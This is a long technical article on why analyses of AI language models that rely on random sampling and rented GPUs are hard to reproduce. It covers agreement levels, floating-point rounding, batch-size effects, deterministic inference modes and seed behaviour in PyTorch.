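# Reproducibility of AI Model Analyses That Depend on Random Sampling and Rented Hardware

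## The steps from a trained model to a published figure, and what it means for a rerun to agree

In computational research, a published analysis is reproducible if someone who repeats it can get the reported results. The idea took its present form in the early 1990s, when the geophysicist Jon Claerbout urged colleagues who processed seismic recordings to publish their data and code with their papers. According to the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), the proposal rested on the assumption that the same data and methods would give the same results.

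Many studies of AI language models begin by sampling text at random from a model, using GPUs (chips that do many calculations in parallel) rented by the hour. Someone who runs the same code on another rented machine usually gets different text and slightly different numbers. Whether that counts as a failure depends on which steps they reran and how closely they expected the results to match.

### From weights to a figure

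In a hypothetical but ordinary study, a researcher wants to know whether she can tell from a language model's internal state, before the model has written its final answer, that the answer will be correct. She picks a model with 7 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses in every later calculation. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer lets anyone download the weights. She downloads a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, in this case the end.

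By then, training has already introduced randomness into the model. Coakley (2024), in *ML Reproducibility*, lists the sources: random initial weights, shuffling of the data and the order of the batches, and, in some models, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Coakley also cites a study in which accuracy varied by as much as 10.8% across 16 identical training runs. Our researcher can ignore this randomness because she and anyone who checks her work start from the finished file.

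She then has the model answer 500 arithmetic word problems, 20 times each. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the sampling program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the researcher chooses. If one token's score exceeds another's by 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely at $T = 1$ and about 7.4 times as likely at $T = 0.5$. Lower temperatures therefore favour the highest-scoring token more strongly, and by convention a temperature of zero means always taking it. At any higher temperature, the program draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the text ends. Each complete text sampled for a prompt is called a rollout, so she ends up with 10,000 of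 them.

The draws come from a pseudorandom generator, a routine that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value, the seed. On a given software and hardware setup, the same seed always yields the same sequence of numbers, but it can still yield different text on another platform. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) explains the reason for the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3: a seed fixes the random numbers but not the arithmetic they pass through. That arithmetic depends on the platform, which is the hardware together with the compiler, libraries and default settings that run on it.

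The researcher next records activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer of the model computes at a token position. She records one per rollout, from layer 16 of 32, at the last token before the final answer. If each vector has 4,096 entries, she now has about 41 million numbers. Reading activations involves no random draw, but the values can still differ slightly on another GPU because processors round and do not all add numbers in the same order.

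She then fits a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict from the activation alone whether the rollout's answer is correct. This step is also random, because she randomly assigns 400 of the problems to fitting and 100 to testing, and the fitting program may shuffle its input. Suppose the probe is right on 71% of the test rollouts.

She computes an interval for that figure by bootstrap resampling. Her program draws 100 problems from the 100 test problems with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the accuracy. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the values, say 67% to 75%. It resamples whole problems because the 20 rollouts of one problem resemble each other, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. Pazienza follows the same procedure with proteins instead of word problems,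 also with 10,000 replicates, and publishes the bootstrap's seed (2026).

The published figure shows a bar at 71% with its interval and a dashed line at 65%, roughly the score of a classifier that guesses "correct" every time. The researcher had decided beforehand that she would claim the activations predict correctness only if the whole interval lay above that line.

### Regeneration and reanalysis

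This study uses random draws in training, sampling, the probe and the bootstrap, and some of these steps are far harder to repeat than others. Fitting the probe and running the bootstrap take a few minutes on a laptop, so a reader who distrusts the bootstrap seed can try fifty others. With 10,000 replicates, a new seed would typically move the ends of this interval by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

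Sampling requires a GPU with enough memory for the model. Pazienza gives on-demand list prices for Google's cloud that range from $0.85 an hour for a small NVIDIA L4 to $10.98 for an H100. The bill may be tolerable for 10,000 short rollouts of a 7-billion-parameter model, but it grows with the length of the texts and the size of the model. Almost no one who might want to check the study could retrain the model.

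There are therefore two kinds of rerun. Regeneration repeats the compute-intensive steps (training, sampling or extracting activations) from the model or the training data. Reanalysis recomputes the statistics and figures from saved data without running the model. Reanalysis is possible because the output of a random step, once saved, is a fixed input to the next step. A released checkpoint lets readers skip training. If the researcher also releases her rollouts and activations, readers can skip sampling and extraction too, and start with the steps that need little compute. The National Academies recommend releasing saved outputs for steps that are nondeterministic and cannot be repeated even in principle.

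Researchers disagree about how much the easier kind of rerun is worth. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, argues that having other people run the same program on the same hardware has "little if any value", because only the person pushing the button has changed. Gundersen prefers running the code on a different computer with different supporting software, because that introduces some variation. The objection has force because reanalyzing the 10,000 saved rollouts cannot reveal that they were a lucky draw, and a bug in the probe code will give the same wrong answer every time.

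Rerunning a paper's analysis fails surprisingly often. A National Academies report describes a political science journal that contracts with a university to rerun the analysis of every article before publication. Only 8 of the first 116 articles passed on the first attempt. Open code also lets readers find bugs that a rerun would repeat, and the same report mentions an economist whose attempt to reproduce earlier results exposed errors in a widely used statistics program. Reanalysis is a rather good way to check that a published number came from the published data, though it only weakly tests whether the claim is true.

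### Four levels of agreement

When a colleague reruns all or part of the study, any of four levels of similarity between the results could count as agreement.

**Bitwise agreement** means that the two runs produce exactly the same bits. The colleague's activation files would match the originals in every digit of all 41 million numbers. This is easy to check, but it is far stricter than anyone needs for a probe's accuracy. *Building a Vision for Reproducibility in the Cyberinfrastructure Ecosystem* (Chapp, Stodden and Taufer, 2020) lists planetary orbit calculations and supernova simulations among the applications that do require it.

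**Output agreement** means the two runs produce the same discrete outputs, though the underlying numbers may differ. Here the colleague gets the same tokens in the same order, but the activations differ in the later digits. One can report output agreement as a rate, such as 9,200 of the 10,000 rollouts matching token for token.

**Estimate agreement** means that the two runs give the same statistic within a tolerance stated beforehand. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a rerun at 70.4% agrees with the original 71%, but a rerun at 73% does not. The tolerance should depend on the kind of rerun. Reanalysis of saved activations with the same split and seeds should match every digit in the paper. If the colleague samples new text, two correct runs can differ by about a point by chance, so a tolerance of a tenth of a point would be too strict.

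**Conclusion agreement** means that both runs lead to the same verdict under the same decision rule. Here, the whole interval must lie above 65%. A rerun with an interval of 72% to 80% would miss the original estimate by a wide margin and still support the same claim.

Bitwise agreement at every step guarantees agreement at the other three levels, but agreement between estimates does not guarantee agreement between conclusions. If the original interval had started at 65.2%, a rerun whose interval started at 64.8% would have reversed the conclusion, even with the two estimates within a point of each other. The online guide *Reproducibility definition* explains that bitwise equivalence is easy to assess but too strict, while judging whether an output supports an inference is scientifically meaningful but requires experts, who may disagree. Fixing a decision rule in advance removes some of that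 disagreement.

AlphaFold 3 shows how much the levels of agreement can differ in practice. For each input and seed, it samples five candidate structures and ranks them by confidence score. Pazienza ran it with the same inputs, weights and seeds on two generations of Google's TPU, a chip built for machine learning. None of the 1,500 pairs of structures was identical bit for bit. The top-ranked candidate, an output in the sense used here, changed in 18.0% of 300 predictions. Pazienza also recorded whether the top-ranked structure placed a small molecule correctly in its protein, and that result changed in only 3.7% of predictions. This measure corresponds only loosely to conclusion agreement because it assesses single predictions rather than a whole study. Even so, reporting only the first or last of these figures could mislead readers about how much the results differed between the two chips.

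### How the levels relate to established terms

Gundersen's similar scheme divides an experiment into outcome, analysis and interpretation. In an image-classification experiment, the outcome is the labels the program assigns, the analysis is the error rate, and the interpretation is the conclusion that the program rivals human performance. An experiment is outcome reproducible if independent investigators get the same outcome. It is analysis reproducible if the outcome differs but the same analysis leads to the same interpretation. It is interpretation reproducible if the interpretation is the same even if the outcome and analysis differ.

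Interpretation reproducibility is close to conclusion agreement, and analysis reproducibility is close to estimate agreement, although Gundersen sets no numerical tolerance. Outcome reproducibility covers both bitwise and output agreement. The difference between those two hardly matters for image labels, but it matters in a study of activations, because a rerun can produce the same 10,000 texts with slightly different vectors, and the probe takes those vectors as input. Such a study also has several outcomes in a row (rollouts, activations, the probe's predictions), and a rerun can match the first and miss the second. Gundersen also notes that nobody can establish outcome reproducibility unless the original outcomes are shared for comparison, so the researcher would have to share hers.

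The National Academies distinguish reproducibility from replicability by whether the data are the same. They define reproducibility as obtaining consistent results using the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability is obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. When reproducing a result, they consider it reasonable to expect bitwise identity in most cases, but they accept an agreed range of variation where researchers understand the numerical reasons for it.

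Reanalyzing the saved rollouts clearly fits the definition of reproducibility. Regenerating them is harder to classify. Sampling with a new seed collects new data, so the attempt is a replication. A colleague who keeps the seed, weights and prompts is trying to reproduce the study, but if a different GPU changes the text, they unintentionally collect new data.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose journals and conferences award badges to papers with checked code and data, classifies reruns by who does them and with what. In *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), repeatability means that a researcher can reliably repeat her own computation. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines the other two terms. Reproducibility means that an independent group gets the same result with the original authors' artifacts (their code, data and scripts), and replicability means that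 an independent group gets it with artifacts developed entirely on its own. Older papers may use these two terms the other way round, because ACM swapped their definitions in 2020 to match usage in other sciences. ACM asks for results to agree within a tolerance acceptable for the type of experiment, and adds that differences should not change a paper's main claims. Its standard therefore combines estimate agreement with conclusion agreement.

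Laid out by team and setup, the three terms leave one cell empty:

| | Same experimental setup | Different experimental setup |
|---|---|---|
| **Same team** | Repeatability | (no term) |
| **Different team** | Reproducibility | Replicability |

Pazienza points out that the ACM has no term for the same team moving its work to another platform. This is common on rented hardware. A researcher might sample rollouts on an A100 in March, then find that the provider has only H100s when a reviewer asks for another thousand in June. Shared computing centres can also make the switch without the user choosing it. Pazienza read 28 guides that such centres publish for AlphaFold 3 users. Seven let the same job run on any of several GPU types or suggest CPUs when the GPUs are busy, and none of the 28 warns that the same seed can give a different result on another type of GPU.

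Other vocabularies cover part of the gap. Coakley uses "portability" for the ability to move an experiment to different hardware and run it there, and notes that this does not guarantee the same results. PRIMAD, a model that Chapp and colleagues apply to scientific computing, breaks an experiment into platform, research objective, implementation, methods, actors and data. Platform and actors are separate entries, so one can record that the hardware changed and the people did not. Neither vocabulary describes how closely the results matched. A useful report of the June rerun would therefore state that the same team ran the same code on an H100 instead of an A100, and that the estimates agreed within one percentage point.

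## Why the same calculation gives different numbers on different GPUs

If the researcher feeds the same finished rollout to the A100 in March and to the H100 in June, the two layer-16 activations will probably differ in their later digits. The differences come from rounding and the order in which each chip adds numbers.

*OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can audit step by step, distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility, two properties that people often confuse. A deterministic computation returns the same result every time on the same machine in the same environment. A bitwise reproducible computation also returns exactly the same bits on different hardware. Most available remedies provide only determinism.

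### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which are binary versions of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits, 23 of them for the mantissa. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for the exponent, which leaves 7 for the mantissa, compared with 10 in FP16. Language models commonly run in BF16.

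With 7 mantissa bits, the next BF16 number after 1 is 1 + 1/128, or 1.0078125. A result that falls between the two goes to whichever is nearer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show what this does to the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose exact value is 1.0043. In BF16, to within the rounding of the two small numbers themselves:

$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 \;\to\; 1.0078125$$

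$$(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \;\to\; 1 + 0.0027 \;\to\; 1$$

The halfway point between the two neighbours is about 1.0039. Adding the small numbers together first gives a sum large enough to take the total past that point, but if they are added to 1 separately, each is too small and is lost to rounding. In FP32 the step above 1 is only about 0.00000012, and both orders give the same number, very close to 1.0043.

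The order of addition can still change the result in FP32. In Yuan and colleagues' other example, adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in a different order changes the last binary digit of the result in both BF16 and FP32. The two results differ by about 0.001 in BF16 and about 0.000000015 in FP32. Addition in these formats is non-associative, which means that $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$.

A model computes an enormous number of such sums. Activations in the researcher's model have 4,096 entries, so a single output of a matrix multiplication can be a sum of 4,096 products. Each of the 32 layers also passes its rounding errors on to the next.

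### What changes the order

*OPEN-1B* explains that a GPU may split a long sum across thousands of lanes and combine the partial results in a pattern specific to the chip, while a CPU adds from end to end. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) reports that most matrix libraries, including NVIDIA's cuBLAS, sum in different orders on different hardware. Even single operations can differ in precision. The instruction that computes $1/x$ differs between x86 processors, and the logarithm function differs between two widely used mathematical libraries.

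The number of GPUs can affect the result when several share one model. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of a sum, and a communication step called all-reduce adds the parts. Using four GPUs instead of two splits the sum into four parts instead of two, which changes how the numbers are grouped. With the classical ring-based all-reduce, the order of addition also depends on a token's position in the batch, according to *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026).

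A batch is the set of requests that a GPU processes together. Servers form batches from whatever requests are waiting, and GPU routines called kernels divide the work differently depending on the batch's size. Gond and colleagues describe a common technique called split-K, which is used when a small batch has too few separate sums to keep the GPU busy. The library may then cut each sum into pieces, compute the pieces in parallel and add the results. With a larger batch, it may use fewer pieces or none. A prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the server, even though their texts aren't part of its calculation.

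The same GPU can also run different kernels for the same operation. *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch, describes an optional feature that times several algorithms for convolution (an operation common in image models) and keeps the fastest. Timing noise can change which algorithm it picks on the next run, even on the same machine. PyTorch also offers four implementations of attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. It does not guarantee that any two of them give bit-for-bit identical results on the same input.

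Recompiling the program can also change the arithmetic. Xie and colleagues note that compilers may rewrite $(a+b)\cdot c$ as $a\cdot c+b\cdot c$, or merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Partly for such reasons, PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across platforms or releases. A researcher who upgrades her software may get different numbers on the same chip.

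### How a rounding error becomes a different text

The scores from which a model picks its next token carry these errors too. At temperature zero, a small error has no effect unless it changes which token scores highest. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, and let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be the amounts by which a new setup shifts the two. The runner-up overtakes the leader if

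$$\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 > \Delta.$$

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, report a typical shift of about 0.026 between BF16 and FP16. If two tokens shared all the probability and their logits differed by that amount, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be 50.65% and 49.35%. Switching precision therefore changes which token ranks first mostly when the top two are nearly tied.

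Yuan and colleagues show one such case in BF16. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question and preceding text, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities implies a gap of 0.125 between the scores, which is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32, so the two runs probably differ by a single rounding step.

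Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the outputs drift apart. Gond and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generate 512-token answers to 350 requests one at a time, then repeated the requests while the server batched them as they arrived. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first difference, though, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

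Long answers are therefore much more likely to diverge. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, about 40% of 512-token answers would diverge, and almost all 10,000-token answers would.

### The main cause on a fixed machine

Hosted models often return different text for the same prompt at temperature zero, even when the GPU and software stay the same. Researchers disagree about the main reason.

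The older explanation is concurrency. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and they finish in an unpredictable order. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an atomic addition), the order of addition changes from run to run. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, writing that thread scheduling determines the order in which a GPU adds values.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He with the company, offers another explanation, which is that the batch size changes with the load on the server. In the forward pass, the calculation from input text to next-token scores, well-made kernels already combine their partial results in a fixed order, so the same batch gives the same bits every time. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines wants large language models to give consistent answers every time*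 reports that the company calls the older explanation "not entirely wrong" but incomplete.

In the post's best-known test, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 distinct texts. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* also describes this result. It shows how large the problem is, but either explanation could account for it.

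Other evidence also favours batch size as the cause. Gond and colleagues also find that the kernels in a language model's forward pass use no atomic additions. PyTorch lists all four of its attention implementations as deterministic in the forward pass. Three of them are not deterministic by default in the backward pass, but only training needs that pass. Horace He and colleagues also released replacement kernels whose results do not depend on batch size, and Qwen3-8B ran deterministically with them. GPU threads finish just as unpredictably under the new kernels, so thread timing alone cannot explain the earlier variation.

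Yuan and colleagues compare setups that differ in GPU type, GPU count or batch size. Any of these differences would change the order of addition even if threads always finished in the same sequence, so the measurements do not establish whether the order in which threads finish also affects the results. Atomic additions are used elsewhere in machine learning, and Xie and colleagues mention some implementations of convolution as an example.

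If batch size is the main cause, a researcher who rents a whole GPU and sends the same texts in the same batches can expect the same scores each time. Renting the GPU is not enough by itself, because popular serving programs form batches as they run, even for a single user. She could do little about thread timing, if that were the main cause, short of replacing the kernels.

### How far accuracy moves between setups

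Yuan and colleagues measured how much these effects change benchmark scores. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Two of the models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, and had a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The other two had a limit of 2,048. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations at temperature zero, in percentage points, on AIME'24 (30 competition problems) and MATH500 (500 problems).

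| Model | AIME'24, FP32 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 0 | 5.74 | 9.15 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 0 | 6.00 | 4.60 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 1.30 | 1.92 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

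The figure that has attracted the most attention, 9.15 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a standard deviation, so the best and worst of the 12 runs must be at least 17.5 points apart. Since each AIME problem is worth 3.33 points, the actual gap is at least six problems, or 20 points, which a lab could easily mistake for progress.

The small test exaggerates the effect, however. On MATH500, where one problem is worth 0.2 points, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about one point. FP16 scores did not always vary less than BF16 scores, since the other reasoning model varied more in FP16 on AIME'24. FP32 scores varied by far the least in every row, though they still varied on MATH500.

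Yuan and colleagues also looked at which settings shift the top token's probability most. Four GPUs tended to produce more variation than two, small batches more than large ones, and A100s slightly more than L40S cards. The researchers suggested reasons for each pattern but did not test them.

They then repeated the experiment with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which is closer to the researcher's own study. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the standard deviation of AIME'24 accuracy across six configurations was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 answers per problem and 0.4 points when they averaged 64. They attribute most of this variation to limited numerical precision.

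That reading seems too strong. With 16 answers to each of 30 problems, or 480 in total, chance alone would give a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points if a typical problem has a success rate of about 89% or 11%. With 64 answers per problem, it would be roughly 0.7 points. The reported figures are about what one would expect if each configuration had drawn fresh texts. FP32 did not consistently help here either, as its figures were 1.2 points with 16 answers and 0.7 with 64. Averaging over many rollouts seems to stabilize an estimate more than extra precision does.

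### The same GPU in two number formats

A model's scores can also change when the number format changes on the same GPU. This can easily happen because a serving program may convert a downloaded model to BF16 or FP16 depending on its defaults. Du and colleagues compared the two formats on identical hardware at temperature zero and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts, depending on the model and the benchmark. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, the range was 59% to 70% across three public benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the rate reached 82%.

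Du and colleagues traced most of the flips to near-ties. They compared 59 TinyLlama prompts whose texts diverged with others whose texts agreed. The median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001 at the point of divergence, compared with about 5.9 for the prompts that agreed. In 30 of the 59 diverging cases, BF16 had rounded both scores to the same number. Rounding errors of similar size had built up through the layers in both groups, so the size of the errors did not explain why some prompts diverged.

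Some of the flips changed answers as well as wording. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 19% of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. To rerun the analysis, readers therefore need the methods section to give the number format as well as the model, seed and temperature.

### Remedies for one kind of machine

The easiest first step is to use PyTorch's deterministic settings. One setting makes PyTorch use deterministic algorithms where they are available and stop with an error for operations known to have none. Another turns off the speed trials used to choose a convolution algorithm. Deterministic operations are often slower, according to PyTorch's documentation, which gives no general figure. With such settings, Du and colleagues got bit-identical results from repeated runs in BF16 and from repeated runs in FP16, but results still differed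 between the two formats.

The settings guarantee the same output only for the same input, and a batch of 16 texts is a different input from a batch of 32. A researcher who extracts activations this way should keep both the batches and the settings the same between runs, and should specify the attention implementation instead of letting PyTorch select one automatically.

Batch-invariant kernels give the same result for an input whatever else the GPU processes with it, because they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. For example, matrix multiplication kernels don't use split-K, and attention kernels always split their sums into pieces of the same size. A server can then still batch requests together freely.

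Batch-invariant kernels are slower, and estimates of the slowdown vary widely. On one matrix multiplication from Llama-3.1-8B, Gond and colleagues measured 527 trillion operations per second with NVIDIA's library and 194 trillion with the Thinking Machines kernel, a loss of 63%. *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, a blog post explaining the method, puts the loss for matrix multiplication at roughly 20%. The loss depends on the shape of the matrices and on the GPU, so neither figure applies to every model.

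For whole workloads, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic mode slows SGLang, a popular serving program, by 34.35% on average, compared with 61.5% in the Thinking Machines post. Gond and colleagues, who propose a competing method, found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on a fixed set of requests. At that rate, a ten-hour sampling job would take 13 to 16 hours. Many researchers would accept this for 10,000 rollouts, but a company serving millions of users might not.

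Both leading open-source serving programs now include a batch-invariant mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still describes its version as a beta feature, which users turn on with one environment variable. Earlier vLLM documentation listed an NVIDIA chip of the H100 generation or newer as a requirement. The page now also lists the A100 generation, several AMD Instinct GPUs and some Intel chips as supported, along with dozens of models that have passed vLLM's tests. When several GPUs share a model, vLLM adds their partial sums in a fixed order, except for some unusual model dimensions that it does not yet support.

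SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documentation lists three common attention implementations that work in deterministic mode, all of which allow temperatures above zero. One of them, FlashInfer, cannot be combined with SGLang's cache for prompts that share a beginning. SGLang also accepts a separate seed for each request, which matters when it draws tokens at random.

These modes do not work in every case. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test that should produce identical text with and without speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model checks them. Even with batch invariance switched on, the test failed intermittently on L4 GPUs, though it passed on other hardware. *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, a copy of vLLM's own task list, puts support for speculative decoding under "nice to have", with a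 note that it might be hard. Leaving speculative decoding off is safer for researchers who want repeatable rollouts.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues object that these kernels address only the batch dimension. vLLM guarantees that results will not depend on batch size or request order, but not that they will match between two GPUs and four, or between an A100 and an H100.

LLM-42, Gond and colleagues' own method, lets the server use its fast kernels and corrects the text afterwards. It works in four steps:

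1. The server generates a short run of tokens, for example 64, in whatever batches happen to form.
2. It feeds those tokens through the same model again in a block of fixed size. Most kernels add in the same order whenever the input has the same shape, so this second pass gives consistent results.
3. If both passes chose the same tokens, the server releases them. If they disagree, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the second pass's token at that point and generates the rest again.
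4. It replaces the stored intermediate values from the fast pass with those from the second pass, so that small differences cannot affect later tokens.

Users can choose which prompts get this treatment. In one test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed repeatable output, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. SGLang produced 931 without determinism and 415 in its deterministic mode, which slows down every request in the batch. When every request needed repeatable output, as all of the researcher's would, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. It regenerated at most 11% of the tokens.

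Gond and colleagues tested LLM-42 only with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on H100s. Its check relies on one platform's kernels, so it does not make text from an A100 match text from an H100. It also makes only the tokens reproducible, not the activations from the fast pass. Researchers who use LLM-42 for rollouts should therefore extract activations in a separate pass with fixed batches.

### Remedies that reach across machines

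Computing in FP32 reduces disagreement between GPUs as well as between batch sizes. Its 16 extra mantissa bits make each rounding step about 65,000 times smaller than in BF16, so many fewer near-ties flip. On MATH500, Yuan and colleagues found that over 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers diverged somewhere among the 12 configurations in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32. They recommend FP32 to anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero, though it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. The researcher's 7 billion weights would grow from 14 to 28 gigabytes and would no longer fit in an L4's 24 gigabytes.

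Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before the model uses it. This needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. The arithmetic still runs in FP32, so LayerCast mainly saves memory, not time. Neither LayerCast nor full FP32 guarantees identical bits, because the order of addition still changes.

Du and colleagues tried to reduce disagreements between BF16 and FP16 without running the whole model in FP32. They recomputed only the final scores in FP32, and only when the top two were within 0.001 of each other, which happened at about 1% of tokens. This added less than 4% to the running time and raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points on an A10G GPU for most of the models they tested. It did not help models whose BF16 results were already badly unstable, and the benefit disappeared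 at batch sizes of 8 or more. Applying FP32 to more of the model lowered agreement from 63% to 44%, so a partial switch to FP32 is not a safe substitute for running the whole model in it.

Xie and colleagues' library RepDL aims for bitwise identical results across CPUs and GPUs. It correctly rounds every basic operation, returning the floating-point number that the standard rounding rule gives for the exact result. It also fixes the order of additions in every sum and turns off compiler options that rearrange formulas, except that it uses the fused multiply-add instruction uniformly. By default it adds the terms of each sum in sequence and gains speed by computing many sums in parallel.

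Xie and colleagues describe the slowdown as mild but give no measurements. Their argument for efficiency applies only when there are more separate sums than GPU cores. Their example easily meets this condition, with over 800,000 sums in a layer of an image model and 6,912 cores on an A100. A language model that writes one text at a time may have only 4,096 sums in a layer, which would leave part of the GPU idle.

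*Verde* (2025), which takes a similar approach, reports overheads of around 200% for small matrix multiplications and 300% for training a small language model on certain setups. Its method guarantees matching results only when each setup uses a single GPU. RepDL supports only FP32 because the units modern GPUs use for low-precision matrix multiplication follow no common standard. Microsoft describes the library as a research project for non-production purposes.

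Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because integer addition is exact and gives the same total in any order, provided the numbers do not overflow. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports a language model whose output scores have the same digital fingerprint on ARM and x86-64 processors. Its faster routines also reproduce the reference results bit for bit. The reported speedups are relative to the project's own single-threaded code, so its speed compared with an ordinary GPU server running in BF16 is still unknown. Using it would also mean replacing the model's floating-point arithmetic, so a researcher who wants to study the activations of the model as people normally run it would be studying a slightly different model.

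## What a random seed fixes when text is sampled, and what it does not

Suppose the researcher publishes the seed for her 10,000 rollouts, and a colleague runs the same script with that seed on another GPU. The texts can still differ, because the other GPU may turn the seed into different random numbers, or may produce the same random numbers but combine them with slightly different scores. The first problem is fairly simple to fix. The differences in scores come from rounding differences between platforms, which a seed does not remove.

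### The same seed, different random numbers

In the PyTorch forum thread *Randn output differs locally vs Google Colab instance with same seed*, a user reported that a laptop and Colab, Google's service for running code on its machines, no longer produced the same images. The user traced the problem to PyTorch's normally distributed random numbers. With the same seed, the laptop's GeForce GTX 950M and Colab's GPU gave identical values at positions 0 to 10,239 and different values after that. At position 10,240, another user's GTX 1050 Ti gave the same value as Colab.

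The two values at position 10,240 were 0.2480 and −0.1346, a difference too large to be a rounding error. It comes from how PyTorch divides the work among a GPU's threads. Each thread has its own stream of random numbers, which depends on the seed and the thread's number. In PyTorch's *DistributionTemplates.h*, thread 0 fills position 0, thread 1 fills position 1, and so on until the threads run out. Thread 0 then fills the next position with the second number from its stream.

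The point at which the threads run out depends on the size of the GPU. PyTorch's *rng_prims.py*, from version 2.6.0, contains the rule. If a program asks for $n$ random numbers on a GPU with $M$ multiprocessors (the units that run groups of threads), each of which can hold $t$ threads, the number of threads is

$$G = \min\left(256\left\lceil \frac{n}{256} \right\rceil,\; 256\, M \left\lfloor \frac{t}{256} \right\rfloor\right).$$

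The second term is the chip's thread limit. For a chip with five multiprocessors of 2,048 threads each, the limit is 10,240, which is also the position where the laptop's numbers changed. On such a chip, position 10,240 gets the second number from thread 0. A larger chip still has unused threads, so the same position gets the first number from thread 10,240.

A quick test can easily miss the problem. A reply in another thread, *Manual Seed Non-deterministic on Different GPUs*, says that the same seed and the same versions of PyTorch and CUDA (NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs) should give consistent numbers on a different GPU. Its example draws a single number. The advice is right for small draws, but sampling from a language model often needs one random number for every token in the vocabulary, and many vocabularies have more than 100,000 tokens.

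Large random draws made with the same seed can differ between graphics cards. The user who started the thread *Reproducibility Issue of torch.tensor.exponential_()* drew exponentially distributed numbers with one seed on an RTX 3090 and an A5000. Both cards produced the same numbers in a draw of 97,000, but the last numbers differed in a draw of 126,100. vLLM calls the same function when it samples text with per-request seeds, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR*, which presents a method for checking whether a company that hosts a model runs it as advertised.

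One large draw can also spoil the ones after it. After each draw, PyTorch moves every thread's stream forward by

$$4\left(\left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{4G} \right\rfloor + 1\right)$$

steps, which again depends on $G$. After a draw of 150,000 numbers, a GPU limited to 10,240 threads moves forward 16 steps, while one with 40,000 threads or more moves forward 4. From then on, even a draw of one number gives different values on the two. If a program draws the noise for 64 texts in a single call, it needs 9.6 million numbers, and even two large GPUs can fall out of step.

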